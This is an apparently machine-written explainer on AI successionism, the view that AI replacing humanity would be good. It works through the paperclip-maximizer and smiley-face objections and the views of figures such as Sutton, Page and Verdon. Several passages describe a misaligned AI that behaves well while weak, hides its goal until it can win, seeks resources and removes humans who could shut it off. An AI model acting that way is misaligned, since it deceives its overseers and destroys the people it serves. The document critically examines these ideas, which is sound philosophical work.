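# Conditional and Unconditional Successionism and the Paperclip Maximizer Objection

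## What is successionism, and where do the paperclips and smiley faces come from?

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for artificial intelligence to replace humanity, either in control of the future or as the beings who live in it. Successionists disagree about which AI should do the replacing. Some seem to welcome any AI more capable than humans, while others welcome only a successor that meets a further standard, such as being conscious. Critics often challenge both groups with the example of an AI that wipes people out and then fills the universe with paperclips or tiny smiley faces. These examples come from a different argument, made in the 2000s, about how a sincere attempt to build a helpful machine could go wrong.

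### The word and its neighbours

L Rudolf L, of the blog No Set Gauge, credits the name "successionism" to the AI researcher Andrew Critch. The journalist Sigal Samuel brought the term to a wide readership in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). The successionists she describes think AI is "our rightful heir" and could become humanity's moral superior. They therefore think it is wrong to restrain AIs, or even to align them with human values, and they accept that humans may go extinct.

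A person can be a successionist without fitting all of that description. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (Kulveit, 2025) defines the term more broadly, as any ideology that presents the replacement of humanity as some mix of desirable, heroic and inevitable. Believing it inevitable doesn't seem enough on its own, though, because many people expect AI to displace humanity and dread it, and it would be odd to call them successionists.

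The philosopher Émile Torres dislikes the word for another reason, arguing in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) that it draws attention away from people who want to become the successors themselves, by enhancing their bodies or uploading their minds to computers. Torres thinks ordinary humans would die out in that future too, and so counts both camps as in favour of extinction. Many of the would-be posthumans would reject that label, since they say they want to coexist with ordinary humans. The contrast between the camps is still useful, because the paperclip objection is aimed at successors that engineers build from scratch, which might start out with any concerns at all, whereas an uploaded person at least starts out with human ones.

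### Control and experience

L Rudolf L distinguishes two kinds of successionism by what humans could lose. "Control successionism" is the view that human decisions and judgements should not steer the future. "Experiential successionism" is the view that the experiences that make the world matter need not be human. On this view, a universe with no people or animals, only AIs, could still have moral worth, and might be better than a human one.

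Humans could give AIs more or less control. At the mild end, AI officials might be provably incorruptible, which would allow kinds of government that no human bureaucracy can match. L Rudolf L, a critic of successionism, finds that entirely reasonable. He objects to the extreme view that humans should not choose or judge at all, even about their own lives.

A person can also accept the loss of control while wanting humans to survive. In San Francisco this is called "handover". *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes it as a future in which people live on as "comfortably maintained inhabitants of a civilisation" that they no longer direct. Teslo quotes a builder at one of the big AI labs who expects this outcome and, while not preferring it, finds it much better than everyone dying. The argument has become public in the last few weeks. In *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, Marshall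 (2026) warned Time readers that key decisions across society could soon pass from humans to machines. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has denied that he or the company supports handover. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) thinks that Amodei's writing suggests otherwise.

Replacing humans as the beings who have experiences normally means replacing them in control too, since dead people can't control anything. But humans can lose control and still be alive to have experiences, as handover shows. A paperclip-making AI would take control and kill everyone, and it might leave nobody to have experiences. If so, the outcome wouldn't count as experiential successionism as L Rudolf L defines it, which requires someone to have experiences after humans are gone.

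### Who holds the view

In September 2025 Samuel attended an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences on the "Worthy Successor", meaning an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. The organiser was Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher who has his own standards for such a successor. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that AI could remain a tool, Faggella replied that this was probably "the only room in the country where most people disagree with you."

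Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI were there, along with people from think tanks that shape US AI policy. Samuel had agreed to name only the keynote speakers. Over drinks afterwards, a biologist told her that AI should work out how to merge with humans and then control its own evolution, and that only some people would survive. A researcher from a major AI company said he was content for no humans to survive, because AIs have learned from human text and so the human spirit would live on in them.

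Samuel also gives a short history of the view. In 2015 Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Elon Musk of "speciesism", or prejudice in favour of one's own species, because Musk did not want digital minds to take over. Effective accelerationism, a movement for building advanced AI as fast as possible, began in 2022. Its founder, Guillaume Verdon, wrote that it "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate."

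Samuel says successionism is not a fringe view. Teslo, writing from San Francisco six months later, says it does not seem popular or common, although she has overheard people say it would be acceptable for humans to disappear if something better replaced them. Teslo is probably closer to right about the numbers, because an event that invites people for their interest in replacing humanity is a poor place to judge how common the view is. But the numbers matter less than usual here, because some of the people who hold this view work at the companies building humanity's possible successors.

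### Hibbard's loving machines

The researcher at the New York drinks assumed that a machine trained on human material will preserve some of what is valuable about humans. The smiley-face example directly challenges that assumption, and it began with a strongly pro-human proposal.

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, expected machines far more intelligent than people within about a century. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) asked how to make them safe. He rejected fixed laws like those Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots, because laws are ambiguous and he did not want "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes." He wanted to give the machines emotions instead, by which he meant the basic values that reward some behaviour in a learning system and discourage the rest. The main one would be unconditional love for all humans.

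In his method, engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into a much more powerful machine, so that it is rewarded when people are happy and punished when they are unhappy. This machine would also learn to predict people's future happiness, and perhaps their health and wealth, and those predictions would be part of its reward.

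Hibbard saw some of the dangers. He warned against reducing the machine's values to a single number such as average happiness, since a machine can raise an average by letting the unhappy die. He also wanted the machine to have no interests of its own. None of this is successionism, though he did end by praising the machines as the fourth great miracle after existence, life and the human mind.

### Yudkowsky's reply

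Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had co-founded a non-profit called the Singularity Institute to work on making very powerful AI safe, told Hibbard in May 2003 that this goal "gets satisfied by quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". Hibbard (2003) quotes and answers the message in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. By 2006, in a draft chapter for a book on global catastrophic risks, Yudkowsky had replaced the mannequins with smiley faces. He asked whether a recogniser trained on smiling people would also respond to a tiny picture of a smiley face. If so, a superintelligence rewarded by that recogniser might tile the galaxy with molecular smileys.

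The route from Hibbard's plan to that outcome goes like this:

1. People train a recogniser on examples of happy and unhappy humans.
2. They wire its output into a powerful learning machine as the thing the machine tries to increase.
3. While the machine is weak, the easiest way to get a high score is to make actual people happy. It does so, and everyone is pleased with it.
4. The machine becomes able to rearrange matter on a very small scale. Humans are now an expensive way to produce a high score, because each one is large and needs feeding, and is sometimes miserable anyway. A smile shape a few molecules across needs hardly any matter.
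5. The machine switches to the cheap method. People are using atoms that could be smiles, and they would object, so it removes them.

The third step is the nasty one because, as Yudkowsky pointed out in 2003, the design would appear to work for as long as the AI lacked the power to replace humans or expected to lose the fight. The builders can therefore learn very little from its good behaviour early on.

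Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, considered this scenario overdramatic. He wrote that even simple recognisers can learn the difference between a tiny smiley and a human face. He also argued that the scenario contradicts itself, because it requires an AI that is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but can't tell a cartoon from a person.

*Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a later blog post, responds to the charge of contradiction. It quotes Hibbard's objection that a superintelligence would recognise expressions better than any human does, then separates two abilities that the objection treats as one. Telling two pictures apart is trivial, since a computer need only check whether the pixels match. Deciding which new pictures *count* as smiles is a different task, and the training photographs do not settle it for objects unlike any of them. The smile of someone with a badly burned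 face also looks unlike the training examples, but it should count as a smile. The superintelligence in the story knows that the molecule is not a person, but it is rewarded for the molecule anyway and has no other reason to care about the difference.

That seems to resolve the contradiction, but it doesn't make Hibbard wrong about everything. His proposal included voices, body language and long-range predictions of human welfare as well as smiles, and engineers who had heard of the problem could put tiny smileys among the negative examples. Yudkowsky's side would say that the AI would then make the next easiest thing to produce, perhaps a mannequin with a voice. Whether a good enough measure of happiness would eventually solve this problem remains disputed in machine learning. For the question about successors, the example only needs to describe an AI that has learned from human happiness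 but keeps nothing of it that anyone wanted.

### The paperclips

The earliest known use of the paperclip example is also Yudkowsky's. On 11 March 2003 he wrote to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology, about a "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He mentioned it in passing, as if readers already knew the example. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used it that summer in a conference paper, "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which was on his website by 5 August. In his version, well-meaning programmers make a mistake in designing a superintelligence's goal, and the superintelligence turns first the Earth and then increasing amounts of space into paperclip factories.

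Nobody has settled who thought of it first. Bostrom must have written his paper some time before the conference, and the two men knew each other's work. In 2023 Yudkowsky offered $200 for an even earlier message he remembered sending, but apparently nobody found it.

Yudkowsky's *Paperclip maximizer* defines a paperclip maximizer as an agent that takes whichever action it expects to lead to the most paperclips. To score an outcome, the agent adds up the number of seconds that each paperclip lasts over the lifetime of the universe. A thousand clips that last one second therefore count the same as one clip that lasts a thousand seconds. The trillionth clip is worth as much as the first, so the agent always prefers to have more.

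An AI with this goal could cause disaster even if its training was not distorted. Almost any plan for making more paperclips works better with more metal, energy and computing power, and with nobody around who might turn the factory off. A capable planner will therefore try to secure these conditions whatever its final goal is. The maximizer would harm people without any hostility toward them, because they are made of atoms it can use and they compete with it for other resources.

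Listeners often feel that such an intelligent machine would notice how silly this is. On SL4, another mailing list, someone suggested that an AI that thought about what paperclips are *for* might move on to report covers and then to magnetic storage. The reply was "What does it matter so long as there are paperclips?" The maximizer wants paperclips for their own sake rather than for the human purpose of holding paper together, so learning that paper is obsolete would give it no reason to stop.

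According to a historical note in Alignment Forum's *Paperclip maximizer*, Yudkowsky says he meant the example to describe an AI whose builders aim at some quite different goal, but whose training leaves it with one that looks completely arbitrary to them. The goal might be to make some tiny molecular shape that happens to resemble a paperclip, and the paperclip stands for any such arbitrary shape. He has since complained that people instead picture a factory owner who orders an AI to make paperclips and gets too many. For this reason LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer* now uses the term "squiggle maximizer" for an AI whose goal humans would consider almost worthless.

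### An arbitrary goal and a spoiled copy

The two AIs leave the universe in much the same state, but their goals relate differently to what people care about. Smiles have a special tie to human welfare that paperclips lack, which is why a designer might choose them as a goal. An older version of the LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* entry treats smiles as a separate case because some goals serve as a measure of human welfare, and pursuing them seems to help people until the measure no longer matches their welfare.

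A successionist may find the smiley AI harder to dismiss than the paperclip maximizer. The smiley AI's makers were sensible people trying to pass on what they valued most, whereas a successionist can easily say that no sensible person would build a paperclip maximizer. The smiley AI is also arguably descended from humanity in the sense that the researcher in New York had in mind. Both AIs are misaligned, meaning they do not try to do what their makers want.

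Both examples also depend on the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named in 2012. The thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. It is about which minds are possible and doesn't imply that anyone will build a paperclip maximizer. Some philosophers reject it.

Yudkowsky once leaned the other way. In a December 1998 discussion with Bostrom, he held that if something really is the objectively moral thing to do, we can rely on superintelligent beings to be bound by the same reasoning (Yudkowsky 1998). Bostrom was not at all certain of that. He pointed out that some very intelligent humans are also very wicked, and he did not see why this should stop being possible above some threshold of intelligence.

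## What separates the two kinds of successionism, and how does the objection work?

The paperclip maximizer is a problem only for successionists whose view covers it, and they often state their view too loosely for anyone to tell. The broadest version is unconditional successionism:

> For any AI, if it is more capable than humanity, its inheriting the world is good.

Shapira, in *Debate with @lumpenspace (AI Accelerationist)*, describes much the same idea as an AI being a worthy successor "by virtue of being intelligent". He is a critic of it. Conditional successionism adds a clause:

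> For any AI, if it is more capable than humanity and it meets standard S, its inheriting the world is good.

Conditional successionists believe that an AI more capable than humanity should inherit the world if it meets some standard S, such as consciousness or worthwhile aims. Unconditional successionists can agree, since they welcome every AI more capable than humanity. To differ from them, conditional successionists must also believe that an AI that fails the standard should not inherit the world, however capable it is.

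A successionist who holds the conditional view can still sound unconditional if she also accepts the convergence claim, which is that any AI capable enough to replace humanity would also have worthwhile aims or experiences. She expects every such AI to meet her standard, so the standard may never come up if someone asks her only about AIs she thinks companies will build. An example as silly as a paperclip maximizer is useful because it plainly fails her standard, so asking about it will bring the standard up.

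"More capable" also needs a definition, because an AI might be able to destroy humanity but unable to keep anything going afterwards. *A case against successionism for Galaxy-brain Gavin* illustrates this with an improved ant that is as intelligent as a pigeon but lacks the instincts to dig nests, leave trails to food and look after its young. If these ants replaced the ordinary ones, they would soon die out, leaving no ants of either sort. The analogy is not very strong, since a superintelligence, unlike a pigeon, could presumably work out what it was missing. But it suggests that a successionist could escape the objection on a technicality, by arguing that an AI which kills everyone and then breaks down was never really more capable. So "more capable" here means able to take the world from humans and also to run it indefinitely.

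People also attach conditions to how or when humans are replaced. The philosopher Derek Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that humanity should engineer its own extinction to free resources for artificial creatures with better lives. He rules out force and suicide, and suggests that each human generation could be smaller than the last. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, want to preserve humanity, and would turn to artificial successors only if something like climate change or an incurable virus had pushed it to the brink of extinction. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes successionists who oppose human torment and destruction as more nuanced than people with extreme positions, such as those behind Way of the Future, a 2015 attempt to found a religion that worships AI.

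Conditions on how humans are replaced matter a great deal to the humans involved, but they don't answer the paperclip objection. A paperclip maximizer could wait for the last human to die of old age and then turn everything into paperclips. Only a condition on the successor itself excludes it. Shiller requires successors to have better lives than ours, and Lavazza and Vilaça require a successor that can preserve what is valuable about humans.

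### Four meanings of "deserves to inherit"

Phrases like "rightful heir" and "worthy successor" suggest that AI would deserve the world. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a subject deserves some treatment or state of affairs because of a fact about that subject, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the "desert base". If a runner deserves the medal because she ran fastest, her speed is the desert base. Successionists disagree about whether an AI's capability is a sufficient base for deserving the world.

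The formula doesn't settle what everyone else should think or do about it. Someone who says that an AI deserves to inherit the world could mean any of these:

- The outcome would be good.
- The outcome would be better than a future in which humans remain.
- It would be permissible to bring the outcome about, or to let it happen.
- Humans should not resist it.

Whether an outcome is good and whether it is better than the alternative are separate questions. A galaxy of contented AIs might be good, but one that also had contented humans might be better. If the human future consisted mostly of torture, an empty universe would be better, even though it would contain nothing good.

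Whether succession is permissible is a separate question. Conklin (2023), in *Do we have Procreative Obligations to AI Superbeneficiaries?*, argues that people have an overall moral obligation *not* to create AIs whose interests exceed those of humans in quality or quantity. Shiller thinks replacing ourselves would be the "good and decent thing" to do, but he deliberately leaves open whether it is an obligation, and he would not stop anyone from having children.

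A person can think the successors would be wonderful and still fight them. In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Scott Alexander imagines an alien fleet coming to kill all humans and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than humans and presumably conscious individuals with hopes and dreams. Alexander would still want humanity to fight back, and he bets that even Larry Page would agree. His reason is that the basic rights to life, liberty and property outrank any question about whose civilization is superior.

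Panickssery, in *Why I am not a successionist*, gives a more personal reason. She would not have her relatives killed or sterilized so that smarter, kinder and happier people could replace them, and she feels the same way about her species. She agrees that it would be hard to justify a definition of moral value that requires biological humans, and she doesn't claim that a future without humans must contain less value. But she doesn't think this obliges her to accept being replaced.

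A critic can apply the paperclip objection to any of the four meanings by changing one word throughout. The version that uses "good" is probably the hardest to defend, because many people have no settled opinion about which universes are good, but almost all of them will think it is all right to resist being turned into paperclips.

### The argument in numbered steps

With "good" as the chosen word, the objection runs as follows:

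1. For any AI, if it is more capable than humanity, its inheriting the world is good.
2. A paperclip maximizer could be more capable than humanity.
3. So it would be good for such a paperclip maximizer to inherit the world.
4. It would not be good for such a paperclip maximizer to inherit the world.
5. So the claim in step 1 is false.

This is a reductio, an argument that a claim leads to something its holder cannot accept. It is valid, meaning that if the premises in steps 2 and 4 are true, the conclusion must be true. Step 3 applies the general claim to one case. Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, so at least one of the claims that led to the contradiction must be false.

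Logic doesn't determine which of the three claims to reject. The critic rejects the general claim about capable AIs because she is more confident of the other two. A successionist who is very sure of the general claim could instead keep it and conclude that replacement by a paperclip maximizer must be acceptable. Shiller recognises that readers can likewise treat his own argument as a reductio of the assumptions behind its conclusion about human extinction.

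Step 1 has to cover possible AIs as well as those that people will actually build. Otherwise it could be true by luck. If nobody ever builds a paperclip maximizer or anything like it, every AI that replaces humanity might happen to be splendid. But that wouldn't show that capability made those AIs splendid, which is what an unconditional successionist has to show.

Step 2 requires only that a sufficiently capable AI could have at least one worthless goal. The orthogonality thesis would be enough to support this, but the objection doesn't need such a broad claim. The objection would still work if many strange goals were impossible for a superintelligence, as long as one worthless goal remained possible.

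Step 4 rests on a moral judgement that no further argument supports. This weakens the objection only if the successionist doesn't share that judgement.

### Four ways to reply

A successionist can keep the general claim by biting the bullet, which means rejecting step 4 and agreeing that a universe of paperclips would be good as long as the AI that made it was more capable than humanity. This position is consistent, and no logical argument will change the mind of someone who sincerely holds it. But it is hard to see why anyone else should accept it, since the only thing in this universe's favor is that the AI was capable enough to create it.

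Another option is to reject step 2 and say that no such AI will exist. Shapira's opponent in the debate, an accelerationist who goes by Lumpenspace, took this option. Asked whether he saw much value in a universe tiled with tiny paperclips, he said, "Of course I don't, but that outcome will not happen."

If the successionist means only that a capable paperclip maximizer is unlikely, he hasn't contradicted step 2, which claims only that one could exist. The likelihood still matters in practice, because a person who is sure that all capable AIs will be wonderful has much less reason to be careful. If he means that such an AI is impossible, he has contradicted step 2, and if he is right, the argument fails as written. But the critic can still ask what he would think of the outcome if it somehow happened.

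A successionist who calls the paperclip universe bad but impossible is a conditional successionist who accepts the convergence claim. He treats capability as a sign of something else that he values, so capability alone is not enough for him. He is like an airline manager who believes that licensed pilots never fly drunk. If someone asks the manager whether it would be all right for a licensed pilot to fly drunk, he can answer that it doesn't happen. But if he adds that it would be terrible, he shows that he cares about sobriety and treats the licence only as evidence of it.

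Shiller makes a similar complaint about some of his own critics. He thinks it is reasonable to doubt that anyone can create artificial minds, or could know that they had. But he says that a critic who relies on this doubt "leaves the moral question untouched", and may have to face it later if people come to understand minds better. A successionist who answers the objection by saying that paperclip maximizers are impossible also leaves the moral question open, and would have to face it if engineers built something close to one.

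A successionist can also give up step 1 and add a condition. This concedes the argument but saves most of what successionists want, because the AIs they admire can still inherit the world. For example, a recent article in the newsletter of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, favours a handoff to AIs that think carefully about ethics and act on their conclusions, even where these differ from current human practice. It also warns against amoral, profit-maximizing AIs taking control of most of the world's resources. Such an AI is more plausible than a paperclip maximizer, but not obviously better. It is difficult to find a condition that excludes the bad successors without excluding the ones a successionist hoped for.

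The remaining reply is to refuse to rank the futures. One commenter on Panickssery's essay thinks it is a mistake to assume that "there is some correct thing to value", and on that view there is no fact about whether a universe of paperclips is worse than a universe of people. This reply removes step 4, but it also removes step 1, because the claim that it is good for a capable AI to inherit the future is itself a judgement about which futures are good. Someone who refuses to make such judgements can still say that AI will replace humanity and that no moral fact forbids it, but can't say that anyone should welcome it.

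A person might instead say that good and bad futures exist but that humans are too limited to tell which is which. Lumpenspace comes close to this when he predicts value "of a type that we are not able to understand". However, he also predicts far more of it than there is now, and it is unclear how he could know the amount of something he can't recognise.

### The killing and what comes after it

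Most people first react to the paperclip story with horror at the killing. This is a problem for the objection, because the horror makes step 4 seem true for the wrong reason. A successionist could agree that the killing was an atrocity and still think the world afterwards was fine, just as someone can be glad to live in a country whose founders did terrible things.

In a 2025 article on whether it would be bad if a misaligned superintelligence caused human extinction, Émile Torres distinguishes *going* extinct, the process of dying out, from *being* extinct, the state of affairs once everyone is gone. Nearly everybody agrees that the process is bad if it involves suffering or involuntary early death. Torres then describes three positions on the state of being extinct.

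People who hold "equivalence views" think extinction is bad only because of what happens to people in the process. They would see nothing bad in everyone freely deciding not to have children and the species fading away in comfort. On "further-loss views", being extinct is also bad because of everything that can no longer happen. Torres cites an estimate that the universe could hold at least 10^58 digital people, so someone who wants as many happy lives as possible would consider the loss enormous. On "pro-extinctionist views", being extinct is better than carrying on, for instance because human life contains so much suffering. Most people with such views still condemn mass murder.

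Torres illustrates the difference with a graph that plots the badness of a catastrophe against the number of deaths. For nearly everyone, the line rises as more people die. When the last person dies, the line goes flat for an equivalence theorist, jumps for a further-loss theorist and drops for a pro-extinctionist.

The philosopher Murilo Vilaça (2026), in *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, objects that Torres reviews too little of the literature and gives no clear criteria for treating these three positions as the main ones. He may be right about the literature, but the scheme seems fairly complete as a way of sorting opinions, because anyone willing to compare an empty world with a continuing one must think the empty world is better, worse, or neither.

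A fair test of step 4 should leave out the killing. Suppose humans die out peacefully and by choice, and a paperclip maximizer then takes over the empty planet. A further-loss theorist will still call this a disaster, because paperclips replace none of what was lost. An equivalence theorist may find nothing bad in it but has no reason to call it good. Both can accept the objection, because step 4 requires only that the outcome is not good.

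The pro-extinctionist is a more awkward case. She may think the paperclip universe is better than a human one because nobody in it suffers. If so, she agrees with the unconditional successionist that the AI's future is better than the human future in this case. But her approval has nothing to do with the AI's capability, since she would be equally content with a universe of bare rock.

Torres also points out that people who say they oppose human extinction may mean different things by "human". Nick Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". A paperclip maximizer built on Earth would presumably meet this definition, so humanity in this sense would not go extinct if the maximizer replaced our species. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill count non-biological descendants as human only if their moral status is at least comparable to ours. Unlike Bostrom's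 definition, theirs includes the kind of further standard that separates conditional from unconditional successionism.

### Five test futures

The paperclip maximizer can show whether a successionist has a standard, but not what the standard is. For that it helps to have several futures that differ in one or two respects. In each of these, humans have died out peacefully and an AI more capable than humanity has inherited the world:

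- *Unconscious paperclips.* A paperclip maximizer with no experiences turns everything it can reach into paperclips.
- *Unconscious smiley faces.* An AI that learned from human happiness fills space with molecular smileys. Neither the AI nor the smileys feel anything.
- *Conscious paperclips.* The same paperclip maximizer has experiences, and perhaps enjoys its work.
- *Identical blissful minds.* The AI fills space with copies of one mind, and each copy has the same extremely pleasant experience.
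- *A varied civilization.* Many different conscious AIs live together, and they argue, make things and find things out.

The table gives the verdict that each view requires. The two conditional columns use consciousness and worthwhile aims as sample standards.

| Future | Unconditional | Must be conscious | Must have worthwhile aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconscious paperclips | Good | Not good | Not good |
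| Unconscious smiley faces | Good | Not good | Not good |
| Conscious paperclips | Good | Good | Not good, unless enjoying a pointless task makes it worthwhile |
| Identical blissful minds | Good | Good | Depends on whether copying one pleasant life is worthwhile |
| A varied civilization | Good | Good | Good |

The unconditional successionist can prefer some of the five futures to others, such as the varied civilization to the paperclips, as long as she calls them all good. If she means that AI's future would be better than a human one, she has to rank all five above the one humans would have made.

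The paperclip maximizer and the smiley-face AI get the same verdicts in the table, but their verdicts can differ under other standards. If the standard is having learned from humans, as it was for the researcher at the New York symposium, the smiley-face AI meets it, and a paperclip maximizer might not.

Alexander's essay contains two stories that closely match the extremes. In the pessimistic one, an unconscious paperclip maximizer destroys all records of human history because it can use the atoms. In the optimistic one, AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy, argue about politics and build monuments to the great robots of the past. He expects the default outcome to fall in between, and could call it "catastrophic" or "basically fine" depending on which features it shared with each story. Someone who considers only the extremes can easily agree with him without working out which features matter.

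Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, describes a case missing from the five futures, in which unconscious AI does impressive things. He imagines a world of systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, that advance science and culture ever further with no conscious being there to notice. He doubts that this world has much value, and compares it to living extra years as a sleepwalker who writes brilliantly but is never aware of anything. A successionist who disagrees with him probably cares about achievement more than experience.

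The identical blissful minds are a harder case for people who care about experience. A utilitarian who simply adds up happiness has to count each new copy as much as the first. Shiller wants successors with the best possible lives, but he grants that something of value would be lost if people used all the Earth's resources to make identical creatures, "no matter how good their lives". He thinks that whether the trade would be worth it depends on the details of a theory of value.

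*Eigenism* (2026) offers one such theory, in which a mind's moral weight depends on its connections to others and on what it adds that they don't already have. Trillions of generic AIs would share the credit for what they have in common, so making more of them would not keep multiplying their moral weight. The paper's example is AIs that are only minimally happy, but the reasoning depends on their similarity, so it should also apply to blissful copies. A successionist who accepts this theory needs a standard for the whole population of successors, because nothing is wrong with any single copy.

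## Does any successionist welcome a successor whatever it values?

A person who holds the unconditional view should be willing to call a universe of unconscious paperclips good. Six people have said things that, taken alone, seem to welcome any AI clever enough to take over: the roboticist Hans Moravec, the AI researchers Hugo de Garis and Richard Sutton, Larry Page of Google, Guillaume Verdon of effective accelerationism, and the economist Robin Hanson. But none appears to have said he would be happy with the paperclips, and most add a condition or a prediction that is easy to miss.

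### Moravec's children and de Garis's gods

Moravec, who built robots at Carnegie Mellon University, gave successionists much of their vocabulary. His 1988 book *Mind Children* predicts a "postbiological" world in which our artificial offspring have replaced us. In his 1999 book *Robot*, he calls these future machines "ourselves in more potent form" and thinks we should give them every advantage and then "bow out when we can no longer contribute."

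He welcomed machine successors as kin. He thought culture had long been overtaking genes as the main thing people pass on, so a machine that carries on human knowledge could count as our child. This implies a condition of sorts, because a machine is our child only if it inherits something from us. He expected that to happen, so he had little reason to say what he would think of a machine that inherited nothing.

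Moravec also hoped for a gentle handover, in which "tame" superintelligences would support humans in a comfortable retirement, at least for a while. He was harsher in a 1990s interview with the critic Mark Dery, where he compared people to the second stage of a rocket, which falls away once it has done its job. He said that what matters in the long run is what's left over. This view is almost entirely indifferent to human beings, but it isn't indifferent to the successor, because if what's left over matters, it is fair to ask whether it is any good.

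De Garis, who worked on artificial brains, published *The Artilect War* in 2005. An "artilect" (artificial intellect) is a machine that might be trillions of times more intelligent than a person. De Garis predicts that humanity will split into Cosmists, who want to build artilects, and Terrans, who would go to war to stop them, and that the war could kill billions. His sympathies are divided but mostly Cosmist. He has said it would be a cosmic tragedy to freeze evolution "at the puny human level."

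The Cosmists argue mainly that the survival of humans, one species on one planet, matters little beside the chance to create something godlike. De Garis doesn't require the artilects to have any particular values. He even concedes to the Terrans that nobody can predict how artilects would behave, and that artilects might care about us as little as we care about mosquitoes.

Of the six, de Garis comes closest to resting the case on capability alone. He writes of religious awe at the prospect of building artilects, but a god is usually more than a very intelligent being, and he probably would not feel much awe for an artilect that used its intellect only to make paperclips. He worries about what artilects would do to humans. He does not seem to have addressed what they would do with everything else, which is the subject of the paperclip objection, so it would be wrong to count him as having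 accepted a paperclip maximizer as a successor.

### Larry Page's prediction

Page has published nothing on the subject, so his views are known through people who heard him argue. According to the press report that Astral Codex Ten quotes, when Page accused Musk of speciesism, Musk replied, "Well, yes, I am pro-human". The physicist Max Tegmark, who was at the party, gives a fuller account in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*.

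In Tegmark's account, Page thought digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. He believed life ought to spread through the galaxy and could do so only in digital form. He also thought the outcome was "almost certain to be good" if people let digital minds be free instead of trying to stop or enslave them. Musk kept asking why Page was so confident that digital life wouldn't destroy everything people care about, but Tegmark doesn't record much of an answer.

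Page seems to have held the convergence claim, and so expected capable AIs to be worthwhile. "Almost certain" is a phrase for predictions, and he would have had nothing to predict if he had thought that any takeover by a capable AI was good just because the AI was capable.

In Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk, which dates the quarrel to 2013 rather than 2015, Musk called human consciousness a precious flicker of light, and Page reportedly asked why consciousness in a machine would not be just as valuable. This suggests that Page might have been hoping for conscious machines, and his defence of machines applies only if they are conscious.

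This evidence is thin, since it is party conversation that other people wrote down, and their accounts give different years. But it points toward a conditional view. Scott Alexander, writing at Astral Codex Ten, at first thought the gap between Page's values and Musk's was unbridgeable, then realised that he could side with either man depending on what the AIs turned out to be like. He hopes Page has thought about whether the successors would be conscious, whether they would be separate individuals or something like a hive mind, and whether they would have any use for music. If Page assumed that they would be conscious individuals with some kind of art, much of his quarrel with Musk was about facts.

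### Verdon's thermodynamics

Verdon and a collaborator, both using pseudonyms, set out the principles of effective accelerationism (e/acc) in 2022. They argue from physics that matter tends to arrange itself in ways that capture free energy, meaning energy available to do work, and turn it into waste heat. Living things are good at this, and technological civilizations are better. Verdon concludes that people should go along with the "will of the universe" and help bring about larger and smarter civilizations that use ever more energy.

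On that ground alone, a paperclip maximizer looks like an excellent successor. It would use up the free energy of whole galaxies, although the finished paperclips would be inert. The movement was similarly unconcerned about what kind of successor takes over, and wrote on its website, "We have no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure" (quoted in Astral Codex Ten).

However, the 2022 statement also tells readers not to worry about "zombie" intelligences, meaning capable machines with no experiences. It predicts that zombies would lose out to conscious minds because of a thermodynamic or evolutionary disadvantage. It also talks about carrying the light of consciousness to the stars in non-biological form. Someone who cared only about burning energy would have no reason to offer this reassurance. Verdon evidently thinks a future of zombies would be bad and expects competition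 to prevent it.

The statement doesn't explain why being conscious should save energy. Alexander considers the opposite possibility, that consciousness comes with only a tiny subset of the useful ways to process information. In that case, competition might well favour unconscious systems. Consciousness is also a fairly weak condition, because a paperclip maximizer that enjoyed its work would meet it. Verdon might welcome such a machine, though he doesn't appear to have said so.

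There is also a more basic problem with drawing moral conclusions from thermodynamics. People can have good reason to resist a natural tendency, as they do when they build dams to stop water running downhill. Even if the laws of physics do favour energy-hungry civilizations, that would make such futures likely without making them good.

### Sutton's four steps

Richard Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. He is probably the most eminent scientist who argues openly for succession. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, invited him to explain his view, and Sutton gave an argument in four steps:

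1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, and people don't agree about how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

He concludes that succession is inevitable, either to AI or to humans whom AI has augmented.

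None of these four steps is about what the successor values, so a paperclip maximizer would fit them all. If Sutton thought that whatever is inevitable is good, he would have to welcome a paperclip maximizer. But he goes straight on to say that the possibilities include "good outcomes as well as less good outcomes, bad outcomes". He therefore rejects the unconditional view that his argument seemed to support.

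The prediction is less certain than he allows. In one of the conversations that Lantz paraphrases in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson lists nuclear power, genetic engineering and psychedelics as technologies that people said no to. They did so largely without a world government. AI may be harder to stop because it is more useful and more countries want it, but the first step doesn't show that nobody can stop it.

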